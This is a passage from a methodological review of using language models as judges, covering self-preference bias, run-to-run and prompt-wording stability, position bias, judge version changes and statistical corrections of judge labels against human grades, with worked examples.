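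Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 models that served as both generators and judges. They looked at requirements that a text had failed and measured how often the judge wrongly passed it:

self-preference ratio = share of its own failures wrongly passed / share of unrelated models' failures wrongly passed

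A judge that wrongly passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The researchers left models related to the judge out of the comparison group so that bias toward them would not hide the effect.

They used three sets of tasks:

- **LiveCodeBench:** the judge decided whether a program would pass each of a series of tests, and running the program gave the right answer. Eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's was 20.15 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.78.
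- **IFEval:** the judge checked simple instructions such as "no commas", which software can also check. Eleven of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant.
- **HealthBench:** the judge checked criteria for medical advice, some of them subjective. A majority vote of five judges served as the reference. GPT-5's judgements raised its own total by about four points out of 100, and Gemma 4B's raised its own by nearly 11. Both Llama models were harder on their own answers than on those of unrelated models.

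GPT-5 had a ratio of 20 even though 97% of its LiveCodeBench verdicts were right. A judge that rarely passes other models' failures can have a large ratio even if it passes only a modest share of its own failures. A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues compared programs that were about equally hard to judge. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups.

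Their study also offers some evidence that self-recognition contributes to the bias. They asked nine of the judges whether they had written each text. On LiveCodeBench, the combined ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own programs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. But recognition may not have caused the bias, because a judge might say it wrote a program because the program looks correct, and pass it for the same reason.

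On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparisons than with itemised criteria or single overall scores, which produced similar amounts of it. More reasoning by the judge didn't reduce it. On HealthBench, criteria about communication and emergency referrals produced more self-preference than criteria about accuracy, and criteria about following instructions produced relatively little.

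This is a reason to grade specificity with questions that a reader can check against the text. "Does the answer give a date?" is like the instruction "no commas", while "Is the answer detailed enough?" is more subjective. A precise question still does not guarantee an unbiased grade, since even the LiveCodeBench criteria had definite right answers.

None of these studies reports self-preference separately for specificity. The medical study comes closest. In a second experiment, its eight models judged conversations with simulated patients, and one of the five criteria was how specific, transparent and checkable the clinician's claims were. Ansari and colleagues combined that criterion with the others, so the published results don't show whether it was more or less prone to bias.

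Grading its own text may distort a judge's truth grades more than its specificity grades. Żatuchin reanalysed an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2024) in which four models answered questions using two passages, one found by a search program and one written by a model. The bias towards the model-written passage was about 15 percentage points higher when the answering model had written it, and related models showed a similar effect. A model's passage repeats information the model already has in memory. Similarly, a judge that checks details from memory may approve its own mistakes. This is another reason to give the judge outside evidence.

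### A crossed test for specificity

The most informative test has every judge grade every generator's text. A researcher could run it for specificity as follows:

1. Several models from different families answer the same questions.
2. Human readers grade the answers for exact detail without knowing who wrote them.
3. The researcher removes names, formatting and phrases such as "As an AI made by".
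4. Every model grades every answer separately, using the same rubric as the human readers.
5. The researcher subtracts the human grade from each judge's grade and averages the differences for each combination of generator and judge.

This made-up table has three models. A positive number means that the judge graded the texts as more specific than the human readers did:

| Text by | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
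|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **+0.6** | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Model B | +0.1 | **+0.7** | 0.0 |
| Model C | +0.2 | +0.5 | **+0.4** |

The three bold cells, where models judge their own text, average 0.57, and the other six average 0.27, a difference of 0.30 points. A reader who looked only at model A's row could miss this difference, because judge B grades every model's texts generously and gives model A's the same +0.6 that judge A does.

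The premium would be the same without the human grades, because subtracting the same human grade from every judge's grade of a text doesn't change the gaps between the judges. But human grades are necessary to detect a bias that the judges share. Judge C wrote neither model's texts, yet it grades model A's 0.2 higher than humans do and model B's the same as humans do. If several unrelated judges do the same, they probably share a bias toward model A's style.

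Human grades also help to distinguish favouritism from guessing. A judge that can't tell specific text from vague text may give everything a middling score, so it will overrate its own texts if they are vague, even if it doesn't favour them. Researchers can check for this by comparing each judge's grades for its own texts with its grades for other models' texts that people rated equally specific. If the judge grades both about the same, it probably overrated its own texts because of poor judgement.

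Researchers should put models related to the judge, including models trained on its output, in a separate category. If they count these models as unrelated, the judge's bias toward them raises the comparison group's scores and makes the judge's preference for its own text look smaller than it is. Judges also differ so much that a study should report each judge's result as well as the average.

Adding models improves the test more than adding texts. Żatuchin calculated the chance of detecting a premium of five percentage points when judges choose between two texts. With five models and 200 choices per combination, the chance is 66%. It rises to 85% if the same five models make 3,000 choices per combination, and to 86% if eight models make 200 choices per combination. The exact figures would differ for grades on a scale.

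With eight models and 200 questions, the judges would have to give 12,800 grades. People would have up to 1,600 texts to grade, though they could grade only a sample, because the premium doesn't depend on their grades. A researcher who can't do all this can at least use a judge that is unrelated to every generator, or repeat the grading with one, as *SCORE* did with Qwen3-8B. Repeating the grading can show whether a model's lead depends on grading its own text, but not whether both judges favor its style.

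## Testing whether the scores are stable

The same text can get different specificity scores. To test how easily this happens, a researcher keeps the texts fixed and repeats the run, then changes the wording of the prompt, the order of the texts in each pair, and the grading model or its version, one at a time. Repeating the run is the easiest test, but the other changes often shift the scores more.

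### Repeating the same call

The researcher sends the judge the same prompt and text several times and compares the scores. Any differences come mostly from randomness in how the model picks its words, which the temperature setting controls. At temperature 0 the model picks the most likely word each time, so repeats should nearly always match.

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgements from their 21 judges on three benchmarks: MT-Bench, JudgeBench (350 comparisons with a correct answer) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a better and a worse answer). They also repeated the first two benchmarks three to five times at temperature 0 for most of the judges. Agreement between the repeats, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged about 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, so even at this setting the judges did not always give the same judgement on the same item.

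In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 LLM judges scored 977 Portuguese school essays from 0 to 1000, three times each, at a temperature of 0.7. Nine judges reached a repeat reliability of 0.80 with a single call, and the other three needed two. Depending on the judge, between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs came from the temperature setting. A researcher can therefore make a judge look more reliable by lowering the temperature, without making its scores any better.

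Grading about 100 texts three times is enough to show whether this noise is a problem. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) used three runs because a single run can't separate random noise from a judge's lasting disagreement about a particular answer. Estimating how much one text's score varies takes many more runs, which is why *The Coin Flip Judge?* used 50.

Repeats can also match for reasons that have nothing to do with the judge. In Anand's first attempt, 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies, because the service that passed requests to the models had stored the earlier responses and sent them back. Anand noticed only because each response carried an identifier. Default values cause a similar problem. In one experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the program recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read a judge's first verdict. If a judge's output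 is unreadable on every run, this rule produces perfect agreement. The researcher should turn off caching, compare the identifiers and keep the raw output.

### Why identical errors look like reliability

Each score combines the score the text deserves, any error the model makes on every run, and an error that varies between runs. Scoring the same text repeatedly reveals only the error that varies. For example, a model that mistakes padding for detail might give a vague text a 4 on all five runs, while human readers give it a 2. The five scores would agree perfectly even though each is two points too high.

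Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, shows how large this effect can be. It splits the variation in scores into parts, one for each thing the researcher varied. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrates it on simulated data, in which three models score 120 short texts with four wordings of a prompt and five runs of each combination. These are the parts that affect how the texts rank:

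| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between the texts | 1.089 |
| Wordings rank the texts differently | 0.052 |
| Models rank the texts differently | 0.154 |
| Combinations of wording and model rank the texts differently | 0.072 |
| Runs differ, or nothing explains the difference | 0.108 |

The total is 1.475. If a researcher uses one wording and one model, their effects are the same on every run, so repeat agreement counts them as real differences between the texts:

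repeat agreement = (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072) / 1.475 = 0.93

If the scores should hold for other reasonable wordings and models too, those effects are errors:

generalizability = 1.089 / 1.475 = 0.74

Averaging five runs divides only the variance between runs (0.108) by five, which raises generalizability to 0.78. Unlimited runs would raise it only to 0.80. Four calls spread over two prompt wordings and two models give 0.88.

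Kishore invented the variances, so these figures show how the calculation works, not how real judges behave. But Sunkavalli found a similar pattern in real essay scores. Differences between runs accounted for 7.8% of the variation, less than differences in how harsh the judges were (16.7%) or judges' disagreements about particular essays (14.3%).

Errors that all the models share are harder to detect. Kishore also built a length bias into every simulated model, and the calculation counted it as part of the real differences between texts. The bias did not show in the stability figures or in the agreement with simulated human raters. It appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with each text's length.

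### Rewording the prompt

A judge whose scores are consistent from run to run can still be sensitive to the exact wording of its instructions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven judges with three small changes to the prompt: typos in five important words, three extra line breaks, and synonyms for five verbs or adjectives.

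Item response theory comes from exam design, where it separates how able a student is from how hard each question is. Here each text takes the place of a student and each version of the prompt takes the place of a question. The model estimates one underlying quality for each text, which all versions of the prompt share. Each version has its own cut-offs between scores and its own sharpness, meaning how clearly it separates good texts from bad ones:

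chance of scoring at least 4 = logistic(sharpness × (quality − cut-off for 4))

A text at the cut-off has a 50% chance of scoring 4 or higher. If a typing error shifts or blurs the cut-off, the judge is sensitive to wording.

Choi and colleagues then looked at how much texts with the same score differed in quality, and whether this changed with the version of the prompt. They accepted a relative variation of up to 0.10 and required that at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality reflect real differences rather than uncertainty in the estimates. No judge passed both tests on every quality. The judges did not grade specificity, but they did grade verbosity, a related quality. Its relative variation was 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Qwen3-235B, a large Alibaba model.

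If a new wording raised every score by one point, this measure would not change, because the same texts would still be grouped together. But a researcher who filters out every text below 3 could end up keeping more texts. Comparing the average score under each wording as well would reveal the shift.

More detailed instructions usually made the judges' scores more stable. They cut the relative variation in GPT-4o's scores for how natural a dialogue sounded from 0.28 to 0.10, and to 0.01 when the prompt also asked for reasoning. But asking for reasoning made GPT-4o-mini's scores less stable on all five qualities in that test.

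Bigger wording changes can have bigger effects. Sunkavalli rewrote the whole rubric and checked whether the judges stayed in the same order from most lenient to harshest. The Kendall's tau (a rank correlation) between the two orders was 0.89 for Portuguese essays but only 0.56 for English ones.

Three wordings are too few to measure well how much the scores depend on the prompt's wording. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) simulated a judge that always gave the same score for the same wording, so repeating a call would have shown perfect reliability. The judge's reliability across wordings averaged 0.865, but 90% of studies with three wordings gave values spread between 0.667 and 0.988. Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings and keeping the definition and levels the same. The researcher can vary the order of the level descriptions, the role the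 prompt gives the judge, or the output format, and have two people confirm that the versions mean the same thing. Changing "exact detail" to "vivid detail" would not count as a rewording, because vividness is a different quality from exactness.

### Swapping the order of a pair

In a pairwise comparison, the judge should receive every pair twice, once in each order. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that one position wins. On MT-Bench it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. They also report the flip rate, which is how often the verdict changes with the order. Here are four of the judges:

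| Judge | Repeat agreement | Position bias | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge across repeats but also had the highest flip rate. MiniMax M2.7 changed almost a fifth of its verdicts when the order changed, but its position bias was small because the flips went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. It is therefore useful to measure both flip rate and position bias. Some of MiniMax M2.7's flips were probably noise, since its repeat agreement was also low.

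The size of the biases is less certain than their ranking. A bias of 0.192 means that one position won 69% of the time, which requires at least 38% of the verdicts to flip, but the reported flip rate is half that. Ties may explain the discrepancy. If the calculation counted ties as losses for the first position, a judge that often declared ties would look biased even if order didn't affect its verdicts. The flip rate avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion about Qwen 3 8B.

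Order matters more when the choice is hard. The median flip rate rose from about 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. Choosing between two texts that are almost equally specific is also hard, so a flip rate measured on easy pairs is probably too low for such texts. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited reasoning in models that normally reason before answering, and these models might have flipped less often with their usual reasoning.

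An easy extra test is to show the judge the same text twice and ask which version is better. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, did this 4,000 times with each of three judges. Qwen3.5-9B returned a tie 99.6% of the time, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 95.8%, and Nemotron 3 Nano only 42.3%. When Nemotron did not return a tie, it leaned towards the first position. A judge can pass this test and still favour one position when the texts differ. On 500 pairs of mostly different answers, Qwen and DeepSeek leaned towards the second position, while Nemotron still leaned towards the first.

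The effect of answer order can be larger than the difference a researcher is trying to measure. Anand compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline and found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often, on average, when its answer came first. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons was 7.0 points. The advantage varied by system, reaching 25 points for one, so subtracting the average from every result would not correct for it.

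Two calls per pair, one in each order, are enough to balance out position, but measuring the position bias takes many pairs. If 10% of verdicts flip when the order is swapped, 100 pairs are enough to estimate the first position's share of wins to within about three percentage points, and 400 pairs to within about 1.5.

### Changing the judge or its version

Grading more texts reduces many kinds of error, but it can't remove one judge's own view of which generators write better. Anand expresses this as a limit on the reliability of a ranking of generators:

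highest reliability with one judge = G / (G + J)

G is the variance between generators, and J is the variance from judges ranking the generators differently. The number of texts doesn't appear in the formula. With scores from 0 to 5 on MT-Bench questions, the limit was 0.798 for current judges. When judges compared pairs instead, the limit was 0.986, so pairwise comparison may be better for ranking generators if the order is balanced.

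Judges also differ in how harshly they grade, which a correlation with human scores doesn't measure. Sunkavalli's 12 judges all correlated about equally with the human essay scores (0.47 to 0.56), but their average scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1000, which would be almost a whole point on a scale from 1 to 5.

Moving to a newer version of the same model can have a similar effect:

| Change of judge | Average change in score, out of 1000 |
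|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A change of 133 points equals about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. If a researcher graded last year's generator with Sonnet 4.5 and this year's with Sonnet 4.6, the new generator could seem vaguer just because the judge changed. Sonnet 4.6 also agreed less with the human scores than Sonnet 4.5 did, so the newer judge wasn't better.

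A researcher can detect such shifts by grading a fixed set of texts again with every new version. Sunkavalli calculated that 20 essays would detect four of these five changes at least 86% of the time, while detecting the 19-point change would take about 100. Grading a few texts again during a long study also helps, because a provider can change a model without renaming it or stop offering it, as happened with Sonnet 4 partway through Sunkavalli's study. Recording the exact version is an obvious precaution, but only 38.8% of the published papers in Anand's audit did so.

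*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested whether upgrading a judge makes its verdicts more accurate. It compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four sets of human-labelled data. Only two of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring models showed a clear gain after correction for the number of tests, both from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size up. On one set of deliberately tricky pairs, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. No MiniMax release was clearly better than the one before.

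More accurate judges still showed bias, but less of it. On the tricky pairs, the flip rate fell from 32.0% for the smallest Qwen3 to between 11.7% and 14.7% for the MiniMax models. The measured bias towards padding fell from 0.547 to about 0.13, which is still well above the length correlation of less than 0.011 that Norman and colleagues report for all their judges. The study also reports that stronger judges have less "granularity sensitivity", but it gives no figures and doesn't define the term, which could refer to how finely a text names things or to how many levels the scale has. We therefore can't tell from this result whether a better judge would grade specificity more consistently.

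A judge's rank also depends on the task. Among the 21 judges Norman and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked 17th on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. The abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but Llama fell 15 places in the full table. Kappas on MT-Bench ranged only from 0.376 to 0.511, so small differences could move a judge several places. On JudgeBench they ranged from 0.271 to 0.875. A good rank on either benchmark is weak evidence that a judge can grade specificity.

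### When a reliability figure describes the texts

Some reliability statistics need only one run and no human grades, but Zhu shows that they can reflect the texts more than the judge. Zhu built 210 short science answers from chosen statements, so the right verdict for each item on a ten-item checklist was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers. Its output was readable for 180 of them, and 4.72% of its verdicts on those were wrong.

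Zhu calculated KR-20, a coefficient that measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the texts. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would have scored almost the same as this one, so KR-20 does not measure the judge's reliability. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed. Readers might also mistake two other statistics for accuracy, but even the correct verdicts scored only 0.54 to 0.68 on one and 0.75 to 0.85 on the other.

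Zhu makes a similar objection to the 70% requirement that Choi and colleagues use. If all the texts are about equally good, the reliability figure falls even though the judge hasn't changed. A specificity judge could fail the requirement because the generator never writes anything vague, and pass once the researcher adds some vague texts. Researchers should therefore report the spread of the scores with any reliability figure.

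Testing a judge on cases where the correct verdict is known measures its errors more directly. Haiku 4.5 wrongly accepted 10.4% of the statements that an answer did not contain, but wrongly rejected only 0.1% of those it did. For example, it credited an answer about refrigerators with mentioning an expansion valve when it hadn't. A specificity judge that made this mistake would credit texts with details they don't contain. If the judge has to quote each detail, a program can check whether the words appear in the text.

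### A five-step protocol and its headline figure

Norman and colleagues turn their results into a minimum set of checks for anyone who wants to use a model as a judge:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside the raw percentage of agreement.
2. Show each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the test at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correct answers.
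5. If repeat agreement is above 0.95, make sure that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The protocol suits pairwise comparisons better than scores for single texts, because a text graded alone has no order to swap. It also doesn't include rewording the prompt or changing the model version, and Norman and colleagues used only one prompt template, over five weeks. For specificity scores, a researcher could replace the order test with a rewording test, and replace the benchmarks with two sets of human-graded texts of different kinds.

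One of the figures supporting the first step exaggerates the effect of chance. On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with people averaged 38.6 percentage points higher than their kappa. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to a chance level of about one third, but they calculated raw agreement without tied pairs, which their kappa seems to include.

RewardBench provides a check because it has no ties. Given the judges' average raw agreement, chance alone would produce a gap of about 8.5 points on MT-Bench and 8.8 on RewardBench. The actual gap on RewardBench was about 10, close to the prediction. The extra 30 points on MT-Bench probably come from the tied pairs, which lower agreement and so make the chance correction larger. Reporting kappa is still a good idea.

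### When most scores are 4

Judges often use only part of a scale, so specificity scores from 1 to 5 may be mostly 4s. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that scores bunched near the top of both 1-to-5 and 1-to-10 scales. On the 1-to-5 scale, Llama 70B gave the better of two responses a higher score 50.1% of the time and a higher or equal score 92.6% of the time, so the two tied in about 42% of cases.

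Gondara and colleagues measured how much of a scale judges really use. They take the chance that two randomly chosen texts get the same score and turn it into a number of equally used levels:

effective levels = 1 / chance of a tie

If a judge gives 10% of texts a 3, 80% a 4 and 10% a 5, the chance that two randomly chosen texts tie is 0.1² + 0.8² + 0.1², or 0.66. The scale then has only about 1.5 effective levels (1 / 0.66).

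Across 15,406 chatbot answers, scores on a scale from 1 to 5 had 3.3 to 4.2 effective levels, depending on the judge. Scores on a scale from 0 to 100 had only 7.0 to 9.9, because the judges mostly gave multiples of five. The longer scale still produced fewer ties. With about four answers per question, the top score was tied for 60% to 66% of questions on the short scale and 40% to 47% on the long one. These judges scored overall quality, and scores for specificity could be spread differently.

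*A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) shows that when a judge squeezes its scores into a narrow range, only large differences between texts remain visible. For example, if a judge squeezes a 1 to 5 scale into 3.5 to 4.5, texts that deserve a 2 and a 3 end up a quarter of a point apart, and both round to 4.

It also inflates raw repeat agreement. Scores picked at random in the proportions above would match across two runs on 66% of texts, but their kappa would be about 0.

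A judge may give many 4s because the generator writes texts that deserve them, or because the rubric or the judge is faulty. To find out which, the researcher can add some texts that people have graded 1 or 2. If the judge also gives these texts low scores, the scale works and the generator's texts are similarly specific. If the judge gives them 4s, the rubric or the judge needs to change.

### What averaging repeats can repair

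Averaging repeated runs helps when a judge's score for the same text varies between two values. Suppose it gives one text a 4 on 60% of runs and another text a 4 on 80% of runs, and a 3 otherwise. A single run of each will often produce a tie, but the long-run averages are 3.6 and 3.8. It takes about 40 runs of each text to measure that difference to within 0.2 points, so five runs can't reliably separate the two. At temperature 0, repeats may all be identical, in which case averaging them adds nothing.

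When comparing the average specificity of two generators, it is usually better to use a fixed number of calls to grade new texts than to regrade the same ones, because the random errors cancel out across texts and the sample becomes more varied.

Averaging can't correct an error that the judge makes every time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested this by taking a majority vote among repeated verdicts from the same judge. The number of independent votes that such a group is worth is roughly:

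independent votes = K / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

For Qwen3 on the tricky pairs, the correlation between the errors of different votes was between 0.944 and 0.972. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are worth about 1.04 independent ones. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

Repeated scoring had the same limit for essays. The scores became stable after one or two calls. But on three of four sets of English essays, even the best judge's scores, averaged over three runs, differed more from the human scores than two trained raters' scores differed from each other. Sunkavalli concludes that repeated runs are worthwhile for stability, but that accuracy must be checked against human scores.

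## Correcting, combining and using the scores

Averaging a judge's repeated scores doesn't remove its consistent errors. But if human readers label some of the texts, a researcher can measure those errors and correct for them when estimating how specific a generator's texts are overall. This corrects the estimate for the whole set but can't show which texts the judge got wrong.

### Correcting a yes-or-no label

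Suppose a judge labels 40% of a generator's texts "specific". A comparison with human readers shows that it labels 90% of truly specific texts correctly (a true-positive rate of 0.9) and 80% of truly vague ones (a true-negative rate of 0.8). The texts it calls specific therefore include 90% of the specific texts and 20% of the vague ones:

labelled share = true share × true-positive rate + (1 − true share) × (1 − true-negative rate)

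Solving this for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (labelled share + true-negative rate − 1) / (true-positive rate + true-negative rate − 1)

For this judge, the corrected share is (0.4 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1), or 0.2 / 0.7, so about 29% of the texts are specific. To check this, suppose 286 of 1,000 texts are specific. The judge labels 257 of them correctly and wrongly labels 143 of the 714 vague texts as specific. In total, it labels 400 texts as specific, which matches the 0.4 in the formula.

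Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and shows that the direction of the error depends on the true share of specific texts. The judge in the example overstates that share when it is below two thirds and understates it when it is higher. The judge also makes differences look smaller, so a true gap of 10 percentage points between two generators appears as a gap of seven.

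*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4's labels for 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers of the same scientific paper. GPT-5.4 labeled whether the two items in each pair were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, its true-positive rate was 0.871 and its true-negative rate was 0.968. The researchers used these rates for the correction, and they state that this assumes the rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs.

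### How sure the corrected share is

The true-positive and true-negative rates are estimates too, and their uncertainty widens the interval around the corrected share. Lee and colleagues give this formula:

variance = (A + B + C) / (true-positive rate + true-negative rate − 1)²

- **A** comes from the judge's sample: labelled share × (1 − labelled share) / number of texts judged.
- **B** comes from the true-negative rate: (1 − true share)² × true-negative rate × (1 − true-negative rate) / number of vague texts that people labelled.
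- **C** comes from the true-positive rate: true share² × true-positive rate × (1 − true-positive rate) / number of specific texts that people labelled.

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side. (Lee and colleagues also make a small adjustment for small samples, which the figures below leave out.)

Suppose the 40% came from 1,000 texts, and people labelled another 200 random texts from the same generator, 57 of them specific and 143 vague. The table compares four ways of estimating the share of specific texts:

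| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 40% | 37% to 43% |
| Corrected, if the two rates were known exactly | 29% | 24% to 33% |
| Corrected, with rates estimated from the 200 texts | 29% | 20% to 37% |
| The 200 human labels alone | 29% | 22% to 35% |

The uncorrected labels give the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't contain the true share. The corrected interval is wider than the one from the 200 human labels alone, so in this case the researcher would have done better to ignore the judge.

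Lee and colleagues work out when a judge is good enough to avoid this. If the judge's two rates are equal and it can label unlimited texts, both rates must be above about 0.85, even in the best case, where half the texts are specific. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on votes from Chatbot Arena, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

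They also give an example in which about 200 human labels produce an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. But the corrected share in that example is zero, and a share can't be negative, so the lower half of the interval is cut off. The judge in the earlier example would need about 440 human labels for an interval that narrow, even if it graded an unlimited number of texts.

### Why error rates may not carry over to another generator

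Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them saves money on human labels. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works on a new set with a different share of specific texts, provided the judge's two error rates stay the same. A new generator can change those rates as well as the share, so a correction that reuses the old rates may be wrong.

Suppose a second generator also produces 29% specific texts, but pads its vague texts so well that the judge labels only 60% of them vague. The judge then labels 54% of all its texts specific. Correcting this figure with the judge's error rates on the first generator's texts gives 49%, so the correction widens the false gap between the two generators from 14 points to 20.

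Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an even larger distortion in real data. Two judges marked answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler summarised each judge's accuracy with Youden's J, which is the true-positive rate plus the true-negative rate minus 1, so 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Mistral Large, one of the judges, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. These are the estimates of its lead with Mistral Large as judge:

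| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, same rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |

With shared rates, the correction made a wrong result much worse and still gave an interval that excluded zero. Using separate rates removed this false confidence, but the interval was then too wide to be useful. Because the correction divides by J, mistakes in the rates affect the result more when J is small.

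Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. Even if it could be, using the same correction for both models can still mislead. On mathematics questions, J did not clearly differ between the two models, and their actual scores were within 0.3 points of each other. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

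These judges marked answers right or wrong, but a specificity judge could fail in the same way. Vagueness may be obvious in one generator's texts but harder to spot in another's because they are full of phrases that sound exact.

### Adding judge scores to a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of human grades with a large set of judge grades, and it also works for scores on a scale. The judge grades every text, people grade a random sample from the same generator, and the researcher uses the sample to measure how far the judge's average is off:

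estimate = judge's average on the remaining texts + (human average − judge's average on the sample)

Suppose the judge's average score is 3.8 on 5,000 texts. On another 100 texts, the human average is 3.1 and the judge's is 3.7. The judge scores those texts 0.6 points too high on average, so the estimated human average for the 5,000 texts is 3.2.

If the judge's errors vary a lot from text to text, this method can be less precise than using the human grades alone. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) describes a version that fixes this problem by weighting the judge's scores. The weight is large when the judge's scores closely follow the human ones and falls to zero when they are unrelated, which leaves the plain human average. In the earlier example with 200 human labels and 1,000 judge labels, the best weight gives an interval of 24% to 34%, which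 is narrower than the interval from the human labels alone.

The method needs human labels for every generator in the study. In Fiedler's biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Even the best of these methods can be far from the true value when the judge is barely better than guessing.

### How much labelling this saves

The saving depends on *r*, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores. With unlimited judge scores, *n* human labels are worth at most:

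n / (1 − r²)

| Correlation | What 100 human labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

For yes-or-no labels, Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method of this general type can do better. They also proved that *r*² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge is right no more often than the model it grades. In that case the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many texts it grades. This is a problem for evaluating new models, which are often better than any available judge.

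The savings in their experiments were usually smaller. On multiple-choice questions and MT-Bench, the judge cut the labelling needed by more than half only when a leading 2024 model graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat.

For specificity, the condition compares how often the judge is right with how often the generator's texts are specific. The limit applies if 90% of the texts are specific and the judge is right about 85% of them, but not if only half are specific. Dorner and colleagues note that larger savings are possible where judging is much easier than the task, and spotting exact details may well be easier than writing a good answer.

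The correlations measured so far don't support that. The four model judges that D'Antonio and colleagues tested had rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.67 with pooled human ratings. With correlations in that range, 100 human labels combined with a judge's scores would be as useful as about 114 to 181 human labels alone, though the conversion is rough because these are rank correlations.

### Choosing which texts people label

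A random sample of 50 texts can easily make a judge look better or worse than it is. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use other models to find a more typical sample:

1. The judge and several other models score all the texts.
2. The researcher calculates how closely the judge agrees with the other models on the full set.
3. A program draws 20 random samples of the size that people can afford to label.
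4. It keeps the sample on which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to the figure for the full set.
5. People score that sample, and the researcher calculates the judge's agreement with them.

Across 15 datasets and four measures of agreement, this reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with a random sample. It reached the same accuracy with 32.5% fewer labels, which saved about $1,042 on one medical dataset. The gain was smaller when the method was used only to check whether a judge's agreement passed a set threshold. It beat random sampling in 65% of those comparisons.

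Metric Match estimates how well a judge agrees with people, which helps a researcher decide whether to use the judge but doesn't correct its scores. The corrections described above assume a random sample, and the sample Metric Match uses isn't quite random. The method also works only if samples that are typical of how models disagree with each other are also typical of how the judge disagrees with people. If all the models mistake padding for detail, their scores can't be used to find the texts that would reveal the mistake.

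### Panels of judges

Averaging the scores of several different models can also reduce error if the models make different mistakes. If one model scores lists too low and another scores them too high, the average is closer to the truth than either score. Averaging doesn't remove errors the models share, such as scoring padded text too high.

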